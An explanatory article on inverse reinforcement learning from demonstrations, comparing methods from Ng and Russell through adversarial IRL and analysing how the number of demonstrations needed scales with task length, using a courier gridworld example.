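# Inverse reinforcement learning from human demonstrations: how many demonstrations it needs, and why long tasks are hard

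## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what counts as a sample?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone is trying to achieve from recordings of what they do. A learner, usually a computer program, takes recordings of an expert doing a task and looks for a reward function, which is a rule that scores situations and actions. The expert's behaviour would get a high total score under this function. Normally the learner then searches for a way of behaving that also scores highly under it. Engineers have used IRL to fly remote-controlled helicopters through advanced manoeuvres, predict taxi drivers' routes and recommend routes in Google Maps.

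People often complain that IRL is "sample-inefficient", meaning that it needs too many recordings, and that long tasks make this worse. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as a sample.

### A courier with a parcel

In an example task, a courier moves around a 10-by-10 grid divided by a wall with a locked door. The courier starts on one side with a parcel and has to fetch a key, open the door and deliver the parcel on the other side.

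Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. The *state* is the current situation, which here consists of the courier's square and how far the errand has got: no key yet, key in hand, door open, or parcel delivered. That makes at most 400 states. The *actions* are a step in one of four directions and a "use" action, which picks up the key, turns it in the lock or hands over the parcel, depending on where the courier stands. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state. If the floor is slippery, a step north might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the courier in place.

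A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. The *reward function* scores each state or action, for example with 100 points for the delivery and minus 1 for every step before it. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decision steps in one run of the task, perhaps 60 for this errand.

Some tasks have no natural end, and for those researchers use a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A point earned t steps from now then counts as only γ^t points today. One point at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1−γ), so that number serves as an effective horizon: 50 steps for γ = 0.98, and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sets IRL beside its counterpart in economics, define the best policy as the one that maximises the expected discounted total:

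V = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and r is the reward. The total V is the *value* of the policy.

A *demonstration* is one recording of the expert doing the task from start to end, as a sequence of states and actions. The number of demonstrations is n.

### Copying, inferring, or being told

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner doesn't need to watch the courier. An engineer writes down the reward, and the learner tries different actions until it scores well. This suits chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, much better than household work, where nobody has a good formula for a clean table. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. An engineer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but that leaves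 out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each added term needs tuning against the others.

Behaviour cloning does not use a reward. The learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action in each demonstrated state, and it doesn't need to practise the task. If it reaches a square that the expert never visited, it has no demonstration to copy and has to guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the squares the expert visited. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how small errors of this kind accumulate until the robot is in situations that the demonstrations hardly cover. This is usually called compounding error.

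In IRL, the learner uses the same recordings to infer a large reward for delivery and a small penalty for each step, and then plans to maximize that reward. It can still find a path to the key from an unfamiliar square. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy specifies a right turn at a particular junction, whereas a robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can choose sensibly at junctions the expert never reached.

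To plan, the learner must either know the transition rule or practise in the world or a simulator. It must also make an assumption about the expert, the simplest being that the expert acts optimally.

### Why anyone wants the reward

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to model how humans and animals learn, and to build artificial agents that behave well in some domain. For building agents, they argued for learning the reward instead of just cloning a policy, because the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". In the courier example, a policy needs an entry for each of 400 states, while the reward needs only two numbers, the value of a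 delivery and the penalty for a step.

The other attraction of learning a reward is that it may carry over to a new map. If the door moves three squares, the old policy walks the courier into a wall. Delivery is still worth 100 points, so a learner that has the reward can plan again. Arora and Doshi trace this argument to Russell, and add that even a small change in the environment, such as more slipping, can make a copied policy useless.

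Neither advantage is automatic. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward for route choice to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%. That reward has 360 million parameters, so it is not a compact description.

Transfer depends on finding the right reward, but the recordings alone are not enough to identify it. Ng and Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the courier's. Rawat and Rust give a subtler example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses it. If the expert's choices are partly random, this reward explains the recordings perfectly, but it only restates the old policy. Planning with it on the new map, under the same model of choice, sends the courier to where the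 door used to be.

Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy in every state. The question of how many demonstrations are enough arises only for the third, which works from a finite set of recordings. The paper calls this the more realistic case.

### Demonstrations, steps and practice

"Sample" can mean a whole demonstration or a single step within one, which is a pair of a state and an action. A set of n demonstrations, each H steps long, contains nH of these pairs. "Sample" can also mean a step the learner takes by itself while practising, which researchers call *environment interaction*.

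A learner can need far more practice steps than expert samples. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used an adversarial IRL method to train simulated bodies to move. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner practises until the classifier can no longer do so. The hardest body was a humanoid with 17 controls. The expert, itself a trained program, averaged about 9,600 points, and with 80 demonstrations the learner averaged about 10,200. Each demonstration supplied roughly 50 state–action pairs, or 4,000 in all. The learner practised for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, a total of 75 million, which is nearly 19,000 steps for each pair from the expert.

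Ho and Ermon describe this method as sample-efficient in its use of expert data but not in its use of environment interaction. Whether it is efficient or wasteful therefore depends on which samples are counted. The tradeoff is good when a simulator is easy to run and the expert's time is scarce, but it may be terrible for a real robot that breaks when it falls.

Demonstrations and steps also need separate counts, because 1,000 steps from one run are not 1,000 independent samples. Suppose two corridors lead to the door, and the learner must estimate how much of the expert's time is spent in each. A courier who turns left spends the next thirty steps in the left corridor, so the recording has thirty entries for "left" that all result from one decision.

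A standard formula from survey statistics puts a size on this. If any two steps in the same run have correlation ρ, and separate runs are independent, then n runs of H steps estimate an average about as well as

nH / (1 + (H−1)ρ)

independent steps would. Take ρ = 0.1. Twenty runs of 50 steps are then worth about 170 independent steps, and one run of 1,000 steps is worth about 10. With ρ = 1 the formula gives n, so each run counts once however long it is. With ρ = 0 it gives nH.

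In many real processes, the correlation fades as the steps get further apart, until the current step barely depends on how the run began. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time, and *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) notes that it reduces the effective sample size of a single long run. In the courier's errand, even a longer run would give no more evidence of how the expert looks for a key, because the door stays open once it is opened.

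But counting every run as one sample is too pessimistic. The same 2025 paper points out that this scaling is wrong in general because it ignores the length of the runs. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studied linear regression on data from many independent runs. Once there are more runs than, roughly, the data has dimensions, the error eventually behaves as if all the steps were independent. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026), a physics paper, split a fixed number of observations between more runs and longer ones. It found that the two have different effects, since only separate runs sample the range of starting conditions more widely.

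None of these results is about IRL, but they suggest that a set of demonstrations contains between n and nH samples' worth of information, depending on the task. Each demonstration of a longer task contains more steps to learn from, but there are also more decisions to get right, and some of them come up only once per run.

### Matching the expert or recovering the reward

Ramachandran and Amir, who brought Bayesian statistics to IRL in 2007, named two reasons to use it. One is to learn the reward itself, as when a researcher wants to find out what people prefer. The other is apprenticeship learning, where the reward is only a step towards a policy that performs as well as the expert's.

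An algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm's policy comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, but noted that the algorithm may never recover that reward. Similarly, Ho and Ermon's humanoid moves as well as its expert, but according to Rawat and Rust, the kind of classifier used to train it learns a score that depends on its training environment, and policies built on that score fail in a new environment.

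The two goals also need different measures. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the inferred and true rewards number by number is misleading, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, while a small change in a few places can alter behaviour completely. Counting the states in which learner and expert act alike can mislead too. A courier who agrees with the expert in 399 states out of 400 but never turns the key delivers nothing. For apprenticeship, they recommend comparing values, meaning how much the expert's policy earns under the true reward minus how much the learner's policy earns. This requires knowing the true reward, so it works in tests but not in real applications. It also gives a perfect score to a learner that performs perfectly but has inferred the wrong reward, which is fine if only the deliveries matter but makes the measure useless for finding out what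 the courier cares about.

The dispute over long tasks is about how many demonstrations the learner needs for a given goal and acceptable error, and how that number grows with H. Suppose 10 demonstrations are enough for the 60-step errand. A 600-step version would need 10 if the requirement does not depend on length, 100 if it grows in proportion to H, and 1,000 if it grows with the square of H. Part of the disagreement is about what error is acceptable, since a shortfall of 5 points means less in a task where the totals are ten times as large.

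Ho and Ermon wrote that compounding error, a problem for methods that fit one decision at a time, "is not an issue" for IRL because it learns to rank whole runs. Compounding error is one way that longer tasks could be harder to learn. Their experiments varied the number of demonstrations but not the length of each task.

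## How does an algorithm turn demonstrations into a reward function?

Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so every IRL method needs a rule for choosing among them. The methods differ in that rule and in what information they use from the demonstrations.

### Ng and Russell: a list of inequalities

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with a case that needs no recordings. The learner knows the transition rule, the discount factor and the expert's action in every state, and it looks for rewards that depend only on the state. To keep the notation short, Ng and Russell label the actions so that the expert's choice is a₁ in every state. The expert is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

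(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R is the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table of transition probabilities. Its row for a given state lists the chance of each next state after action a. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list or matrix it multiplies unchanged.

In the formula, the product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state, which is the discounted total reward for a courier who starts there and always acts as the expert does. Multiplying it by P_a₁ gives the average value of the next state after the expert's action, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same average after action a. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the expert's choices increases the courier's expected discounted total. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition and show that the current state's reward drops out, because the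 courier collects it whichever action comes next.

Suppose a world has two places, a hallway and a doorstep, and γ = 0.9. The expert always steps to the doorstep or stays there, and the only other action leads to the hallway. If R_d and R_h are the two rewards, the doorstep has value 10R_d and the hallway has value R_h + 9R_d, so the condition reduces to R_d ≥ R_h. Every pair that satisfies it belongs to the *feasible reward set*, the set of all rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. The full errand has 400 states and four alternatives to the expert's action in each, so 1,600 inequalities define its feasible set.

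A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to this set, because it turns each inequality into 0 ≥ 0. So does a reward of 5 everywhere, and doubling any reward in the set keeps it in the set. More demonstrations can't rule out these rewards, since the learner already knows what the expert does in every state.

The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* describes two preferences that Ng and Russell added to pick one reward function. The expert's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small and mostly zero. The learner adds up this margin over all states, subtracts λ times the total size of the rewards, and chooses the R that maximizes the result. A cap on each reward stops the margins from growing without limit. The problem is linear in R, so standard linear programming software can solve it.

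With a cap of 1 and a small λ, the algorithm assigns the two-place world a reward of +1 for the doorstep and −1 for the hallway. If λ is above 1.8, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero. The expert behaves identically in the two cases, so the difference comes from the engineer's choice of λ. A true reward of +1 for the doorstep and 0 for the hallway would have been just as feasible.

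Ng and Russell's third algorithm represents the reward as a weighted sum of a few features and estimates the expert's total reward from recorded runs. It starts with a random policy and chooses the weights that make the expert's total exceed that policy's by as much as possible. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies the expert is compared with, and repeats. Slides from Brown University (2024) call this algorithm an important first step, but not very practical.

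### Abbeel and Ng: matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into a method with a guarantee. In their set-up a *feature* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state, for example 1 if the floor is wet there and 0 if it is dry. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of k features and w is the list of unknown weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the average discounted total of each feature over a run:

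μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't need the true weights. If the feature expectations of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, and the weights are at most 1 in total size, the policies' values differ by at most ε.

The demonstrations serve only to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. The learner totals the features in each recording and averages over the n recordings, which boils a 60-step demonstration down to k numbers. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations is a bound on the error in this average. The rest of the method is a loop:

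1. Pick any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Choose the weights that put the expert ahead of every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for these weights, work out its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

A simpler version of step 2 needs only subtraction. Suppose the features count lit squares and wet squares. The expert averages six lit squares and one wet one, or (6, 1), and the learner's first policy averages (2, 3). The difference is (4, −2), with length √(16 + 4), or about 4.47. The first guess at the reward therefore gives lit squares a positive weight and wet squares a negative weight half as large.

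The learner then plans with that reward. Suppose the best policy averages (8, 3). It scores 4×8 − 2×3 = 26 under the guessed weights, while the expert scores 22, so the learner has put too much emphasis on the lit squares. It can get closer to the expert by using its first policy in a third of its runs and the second in the other two thirds. This mix averages (6, 3), which is as close to the expert as any mix of the two can get. The gap has shrunk from 4.47 to 2, and the next weights are (6, 1) − (6, 3) = (0, −2).

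Those weights give no reward for lit squares, although the courier may care about them a great deal. The weights reflect only where the current mix of policies still differs from the demonstrations, so the loop can end with a misleading reward function even when the policy is excellent.

The loop produces a set of policies. An engineer can test them and choose one, or the learner can draw one at random before each run and follow it throughout. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) removed both the random draw and the loop. It described a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. This constraint is linear, so a single linear program can search all policies. To turn the solution into a policy, the learner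 sets the probability of each action in a state to that action's share of the visits to the state.

They also assumed that no weight is negative, so having more of a feature never lowers the reward. The learner can then look for the policy whose smallest lead over the expert on any feature is as large as possible. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the learner finds such a policy and so outperforms the expert.

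### Maximum entropy: probabilities for whole runs

Matching totals still leaves a choice open, because many different mixes of policies can average (6, 1). Some of them have habits for which the recordings give no evidence. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, this principle selects the most uncertain one. When actions have certain results, it gives each possible run the probability

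P(run) = exp(total reward of the run) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible runs. Runs with equal totals are equally likely, and each extra point makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. An expert of this kind makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rare.

The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded runs most probable. It starts anywhere and keeps moving the weights in the direction

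(expert's average feature counts) − (feature counts that the current weights predict)

until the difference is zero. Suppose the courier has two ways to the door. The left corridor has one wet square, the right corridor has three, and 8 recordings out of 10 go left. The expert then averages 0.8×1 + 0.2×3 = 1.4 wet squares. With a weight of zero the two corridors are equally likely, which predicts 2 wet squares. The difference is −0.6, so the weight on wet squares must fall. It settles at −0.69, where the left corridor is exactly four times as likely as the right.

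The expert's mistakes determine the scale of the reward, which Ng and Russell's condition does not. If the weight were twice as large, the predicted odds would be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which the recordings rule out.

Listing every possible run is impractical because five actions over 60 steps make more than 10⁴¹ sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this by working backwards from the end of the task and adding up, for each state, the weights of all the ways to finish from there. These sums give the probability of each action, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state. The work for each update grows in proportion to the number of steps, H, instead of exponentially, though this doesn't show how many demonstrations the learner needs.

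They tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by estimated travel time.

### Why random outcomes need the causal version

When the floor is slippery, the 2008 method multiplies exp(total reward) by the probability of the random outcomes in the run. Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses an example that fits the courier well to show how the approximation fails in other cases.

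Suppose a courier earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each step. The safe route takes four steps, for a total of 6. A shortcut along a ledge takes two steps, for a total of 8, but half the time the courier falls into a canal and the total is −100. The safe run has weight e⁶, or about 403. The successful run along the ledge has weight ½e⁸, or about 1,490, and the fall has a weight of almost zero. By these weights, the courier would choose the ledge 79% of the time, even though that route earns −46 on average.

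The formula treats the courier as able to choose a lucky outcome in exchange for a slightly lower reward. Increasing the penalty for falling makes no difference, because the lucky run, in which the courier doesn't fall, keeps its weight of 1,490. If the courier always takes the safe route in the demonstrations, the learner therefore can't account for this with a large penalty for falling. It has to infer something false, such as a penalty per step that is smaller than the real one.

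Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the error by measuring the uncertainty of each action given only what the expert knows at that moment. The courier finds out whether the ledge is safe only after stepping onto it, so the outcome must not influence the decision. The model then follows from three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

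V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q is the value of an action, V is the value of a state, and s′ is the next state. Ordinary planning uses the same recursion but sets V(s) to the value of the best action instead of a softened maximum. An expert who acts this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*. The probability of each action grows exponentially with its value, but any action is possible. The ledge now has an average value of −46 and the safe way has 6, so the courier almost never takes the ledge. When the outcomes of actions aren't random, the causal version and the 2008 formula give the same result.

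The learner adjusts the weights as before, by comparing the expert's feature counts with the predicted ones. Gleave and Toyer prove that this is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. The second description also works for a reward that isn't a weighted sum, such as a neural network. Their proof assumes that random events occur in the demonstrations at their true rates, which is a reasonable approximation only for a large set of demonstrations. If the courier slips by chance in three demonstrations out of five, a learner that matches the expert's averages will wrongly infer that the expert prefers slipping.

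Allowing for mistakes helped in a helicopter simulation by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey. They recorded five noisy attempts to hover, each 100 steps long. No reward made this wobbly flying optimal, and a method that looked for such a reward produced a controller that flew badly. The causal model, which allows for mistakes, produced a controller that outperformed the demonstrations.

### Bayesian IRL: keeping every candidate

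*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, describes a learner that gives each candidate reward a probability instead of choosing a single reward. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate and updates it with every recorded action. For example, there might be only two candidates, equally likely at first. If the courier wants to deliver the parcel, the next step goes towards the key with probability 0.9. If the courier is only out for a stroll, the probability is 0.25. One step towards the key raises the probability of "delivery" from 50% to 78%, and three such steps raise it to 98%. A single recording can therefore supply a lot of evidence, though only from steps where the candidates predict different actions. If the learner needs a policy, it can plan with the average reward, weighted by these probabilities. The computation is difficult, and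 in 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments.

The usual formula for these probabilities makes an action more likely the better its outcome would be if the expert acted perfectly from then on. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues pointed out that this can favor some equally good routes over others. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the door, one through the left exit and two through the right exit, which fork later. The formula gives each exit 50%, so the left route gets 50% and each right route gets 25%. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. The flaw had a small effect on the taxi data, where the action-by-action model matched 77.3% of the distance and maximum entropy matched 78.8%.

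### Adversarial methods: a contest with a classifier

Most of these methods have to solve a planning problem every time the reward changes, which is expensive in a large environment. Ho and Ermon looked for a way round this by writing IRL, and the planning that follows it, as one contest between a reward r and a policy π:

min over π, max over r:  E_expert[total r] − E_π[total r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Here H(π) is the policy's causal entropy (not the horizon), and ψ is a penalty that rules out or discourages some rewards. The maximisation finds a reward on which the learner falls far behind the expert, and the minimisation changes the policy to close the gap. Ho and Ermon proved that the final policy is the one a learner would get by completing IRL and then planning. Both approaches bring the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, and ψ determines how closeness is measured.

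If ψ allows only weighted sums of a few features, the contest becomes Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which fails when no such sum describes what the expert wants. If ψ allows every reward without penalty, the learner must match the expert's frequency for every action in every state. The courier's errand has 2,000 state-action pairs, and one 60-step recording covers at most 60 of them. A learner that matched this recording would have to avoid at least 1,940 others, only because the expert didn't need them that day.

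Generative adversarial imitation learning, Ho and Ermon's method, uses a penalty between these extremes. It allows very flexible rewards, and it turns the search for r into the training of a classifier D, which estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the learner. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. An update moves D towards 1 on the learner's pairs and towards 0 on the expert's.
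3. The learner changes its policy slightly to reduce the total of log D over a run.

The learner minimizes a cost, which is −0.11 for a pair with D = 0.9 and −2.30 for a pair with D = 0.1, so it gradually shifts towards actions that look like the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper about imitation with several agents, still uses the same contest as its starting point and restates it in full.

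When the learner succeeds, the classifier D outputs ½ for every state-action pair. Every action in every state then has the same cost, −0.69, so the final classifier is no use for planning on a new map.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classifier a form from which a reward can be read off at the end. Here D is the probability that a pair came from the expert:

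D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

The learner's action probabilities π(a|s) are known, so training only has to find f. The policy is then trained on the score log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). When D reaches ½ everywhere, exp f(s,a) equals π(a|s) and π matches the expert's policy, so f is the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses the action. Rawat and Rust gave this same reward as a cautionary example, since it only restates the old policy.

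To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g(s) that depends only on the state and a term γh(s′) − h(s). This extra term adds reward when the courier enters a state and subtracts it when the courier leaves, so it never changes which policy is best. It can absorb the parts of f that are specific to the old map, so that g still applies to a new one. In their experiments, learners could use the recovered rewards to train policies after the environment had changed considerably. Gleave and Toyer caution that the theorems behind the method require deterministic environments, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

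Runs of varying length also cause a problem. In Ho and Ermon's method, the cost of each step, log D, is always negative, so every extra step lowers the learner's total cost. If the errand ends at delivery, the learner may do better by waiting at the door with the parcel. The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer cite Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls over. A fixed positive reward for every step is enough to make the robot hop fairly well, so good hopping is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from the expert. They recommend comparing algorithms on runs of fixed length.

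### Where the demonstrations go in

| Method | What the demonstrations supply | What the transition rule or simulator is for | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Nothing; the input is the expert's whole policy | Writing down the inequalities | One reward for each state |
| Feature matching | The expert's average total for each feature | Finding the best policy for each new set of weights, and its feature totals | A set of policies |
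| Maximum causal entropy | The expert's average total for each feature | Predicting actions and feature totals for each new set of weights | A reward and a policy |
| Bayesian IRL | Evidence from each recorded action | Working out the value of each action under each candidate reward | A probability for each reward |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | Expert examples for the classifier | New practice runs in every round | A policy |
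| Adversarial IRL | Expert examples for the classifier | New practice runs in every round | A policy and a reward |

Practice runs can't correct an error in the demonstrations column. Suppose the courier crosses an average of one wet square per run, but happened to average 1.6 in the ten recorded runs. A feature-matching learner will aim for 1.6, and more practice will only bring it closer to that number.

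## How many demonstrations does it take to match the expert as the task gets longer?

In their 2004 paper on feature matching, Abbeel and Ng proved how many demonstrations are enough for a learner to come close to the expert. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k features. The learner's policy may earn up to ε less than the expert's, and the learner may miss that target with probability δ. Then it is enough to have

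n ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a bigger map needs no more demonstrations if the same k features describe it. The formula accounts for task length through the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). With ten features, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, it gives about 12,000 demonstrations for γ = 0.9 (an effective horizon of 10 steps) and about 1.2 million for γ = 0.99 (100 steps). Longer tasks also need longer recordings. Abbeel and Ng cut each recording off where the remaining steps could add at most ε, which is after 22 steps for γ = 0.9 and 458 for γ = 0.99.

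The increase comes from holding ε at 1, which is a much stricter demand in the longer task. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so a policy can earn at most 10 points when γ = 0.9 and at most 100 when γ = 0.99. One point is therefore 10% of the maximum in the shorter task and 1% in the longer one. If the learner may lose 10% in the longer task too, then ε = 10 and the number of demonstrations is again about 12,000. More generally, if ε is a fixed share c of the maximum, the discount factor cancels and the formula becomes 2k/c² · log(2k/δ).

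The square in the formula comes from averaging. In a single run, the discounted total of a feature lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The error in an average of n runs is proportional to the width of that range divided by √n, so a range ten times as wide needs a hundred times as many runs for the same error. Requiring all k averages to be accurate at once and applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, gives the formula.

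Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread between runs. If the courier crosses one or two wet squares on every errand, far fewer recordings will be enough to estimate the average accurately. The number the formula gives is therefore sufficient, but a learner may need many fewer.

For some learners, however, the square is unavoidable. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, studied methods such as feature matching, in which the learner sees the features of the expert's situations but not the expert's actions. With H = 1/(1−γ), they proved that about H²/ε² observations of the expert are enough, and that in the worst case no learner can succeed with fewer, however much it practises. In their hard case, there is a good state and a bad one, and the expert spends only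 slightly more than half the time in the good one. The learner can tell them apart only by how often the expert is in each, which is like telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, and that takes thousands of tosses. Their samples are single observations, so the count does not carry over directly to whole demonstrations. Here too, H cancels if ε is a fixed share of the total.

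Researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning have had the same argument about reward scale. Jiang and Agarwal (2018) proposed capping the total reward of a run at 1 to compare short and long tasks fairly, and conjectured that long tasks would still need many more practice runs. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted this for tasks with finitely many states and actions in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, showing that under the cap the number of practice runs need only grow polynomially in log H. Their result does not apply directly to IRL, because their learner receives rewards and no demonstrations, but it shows how much of the apparent difficulty of long tasks can come from how rewards are scaled.

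The right scale depends on the purpose. A customer waiting for a parcel cares about the chance that it arrives, which is between 0 and 1 however long the route is. A factory that earns a dollar for each good part loses $5 if it spoils 5% of 100 parts and $50 if it spoils 5% of 1,000. Below, *dense* reward means up to 1 point per step, so that totals grow with H, and *normalised* reward means a fixed cap on the total for a run.

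### How one mistake can spoil the rest of the run

Behaviour cloning does use the expert's actions, and length affects it in a different way. Suppose a cloned courier earns 1 point for each correct step and has a 0.1% chance at each step of making its first mistake. After that it earns nothing more. A first mistake at step t costs H − t + 1 points, so with p = 0.001 the average loss is

p·H + p(1−p)·(H−1) + p(1−p)²·(H−2) + … + p(1−p)^(H−1)

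The loss is about 4.9 points out of 100 for a task of 100 steps, and about 368 out of 1,000 for a task of 1,000 steps. The task is ten times as long, but the loss is 75 times as large. Expressing the loss as a share of the possible points removes only part of the effect, because that share still rises from 5% to 37%.

While the loss is small, it is close to pH²/2. It grows with the square of H because a longer task has more steps where a mistake can happen, and each mistake ruins more of the steps that follow. The growth slows once most runs contain a mistake, because a run can't lose more than H points. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this compounding error in 2010.

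The result depends heavily on the assumption that everything after a mistake is lost. If the courier could return to its route at once and lost only one point per mistake, the average loss would be 0.1 points over 100 steps and 1 point over 1,000, the same share of the total in both cases.

### States that no demonstration visited

The calculation above assumes an error rate of 0.1%, but the error rate depends on the number of demonstrations. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out this relationship in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They considered a task with |S| states, dense reward, and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The right action in a state may change from one step to the next, so the learner has to learn it separately for each state at each step.

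A cloning learner can copy the expert wherever some demonstration visited that state at that step. It makes mistakes only where it has to guess. After n demonstrations, the chance that a new run is in an unvisited state at any particular step is at most about |S|/n. The chance that this has happened at least once by step t is then at most about t|S|/n, and in the worst case the learner earns nothing from there on. Adding up the lost points over all H steps gives a total loss of order

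|S|H² / n

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. If the learner is allowed to fall short of the expert by a fixed number of points, a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations, but it needs only ten times as many if the allowed shortfall is a fixed share of the total points.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no other method can do better in general without a model of the world. Their proof uses a task with one common state, many rare states that each come up with probability 1/(n+1), and a dead end. The expert's action leads to a new state drawn at random from the common and rare states. Any other action leads to the dead end, where the learner stays and earns nothing. Each rare state has about a 37% chance of being absent from all n demonstrations at a given step. If the learner reaches a state that is absent, it doesn't know what the expert would do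 there or where each action leads, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess loses it all reward for the rest of the run.

Rajaraman and colleagues found that the same limit holds when the learner carries out n runs itself and can ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches. The limit remains because the learner can't ask about states it hasn't reached. This is a worst-case result. The rare states in the hard task have probabilities chosen according to n, so the task gets harder to cover as the number of demonstrations rises. A real errand doesn't change with the number of demonstrations, and asking the expert can help a lot when mistakes are easy to correct.

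A learner that uses IRL has an advantage because it knows the transition rule or can practise. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, for a learner that knows the transition rule exactly. It copies the expert where the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere it chooses actions that make its state visits match an estimate of the expert's as closely as possible. Its loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/n, and also at most of order H√(|S|/n).

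Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, use driving to show why the model helps. A driver who knows how the car moves can work out how to get back onto the road after leaving it, without having seen anyone do it. One mistake then spoils much less than the rest of the run. The paper also shows that MIMIC-MD is a special case of a contest between a reward and a policy, the same framework that covers Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. MIMIC-MD is therefore in the same family as adversarial IRL, although its purpose is to find a good policy, not to identify the reward.

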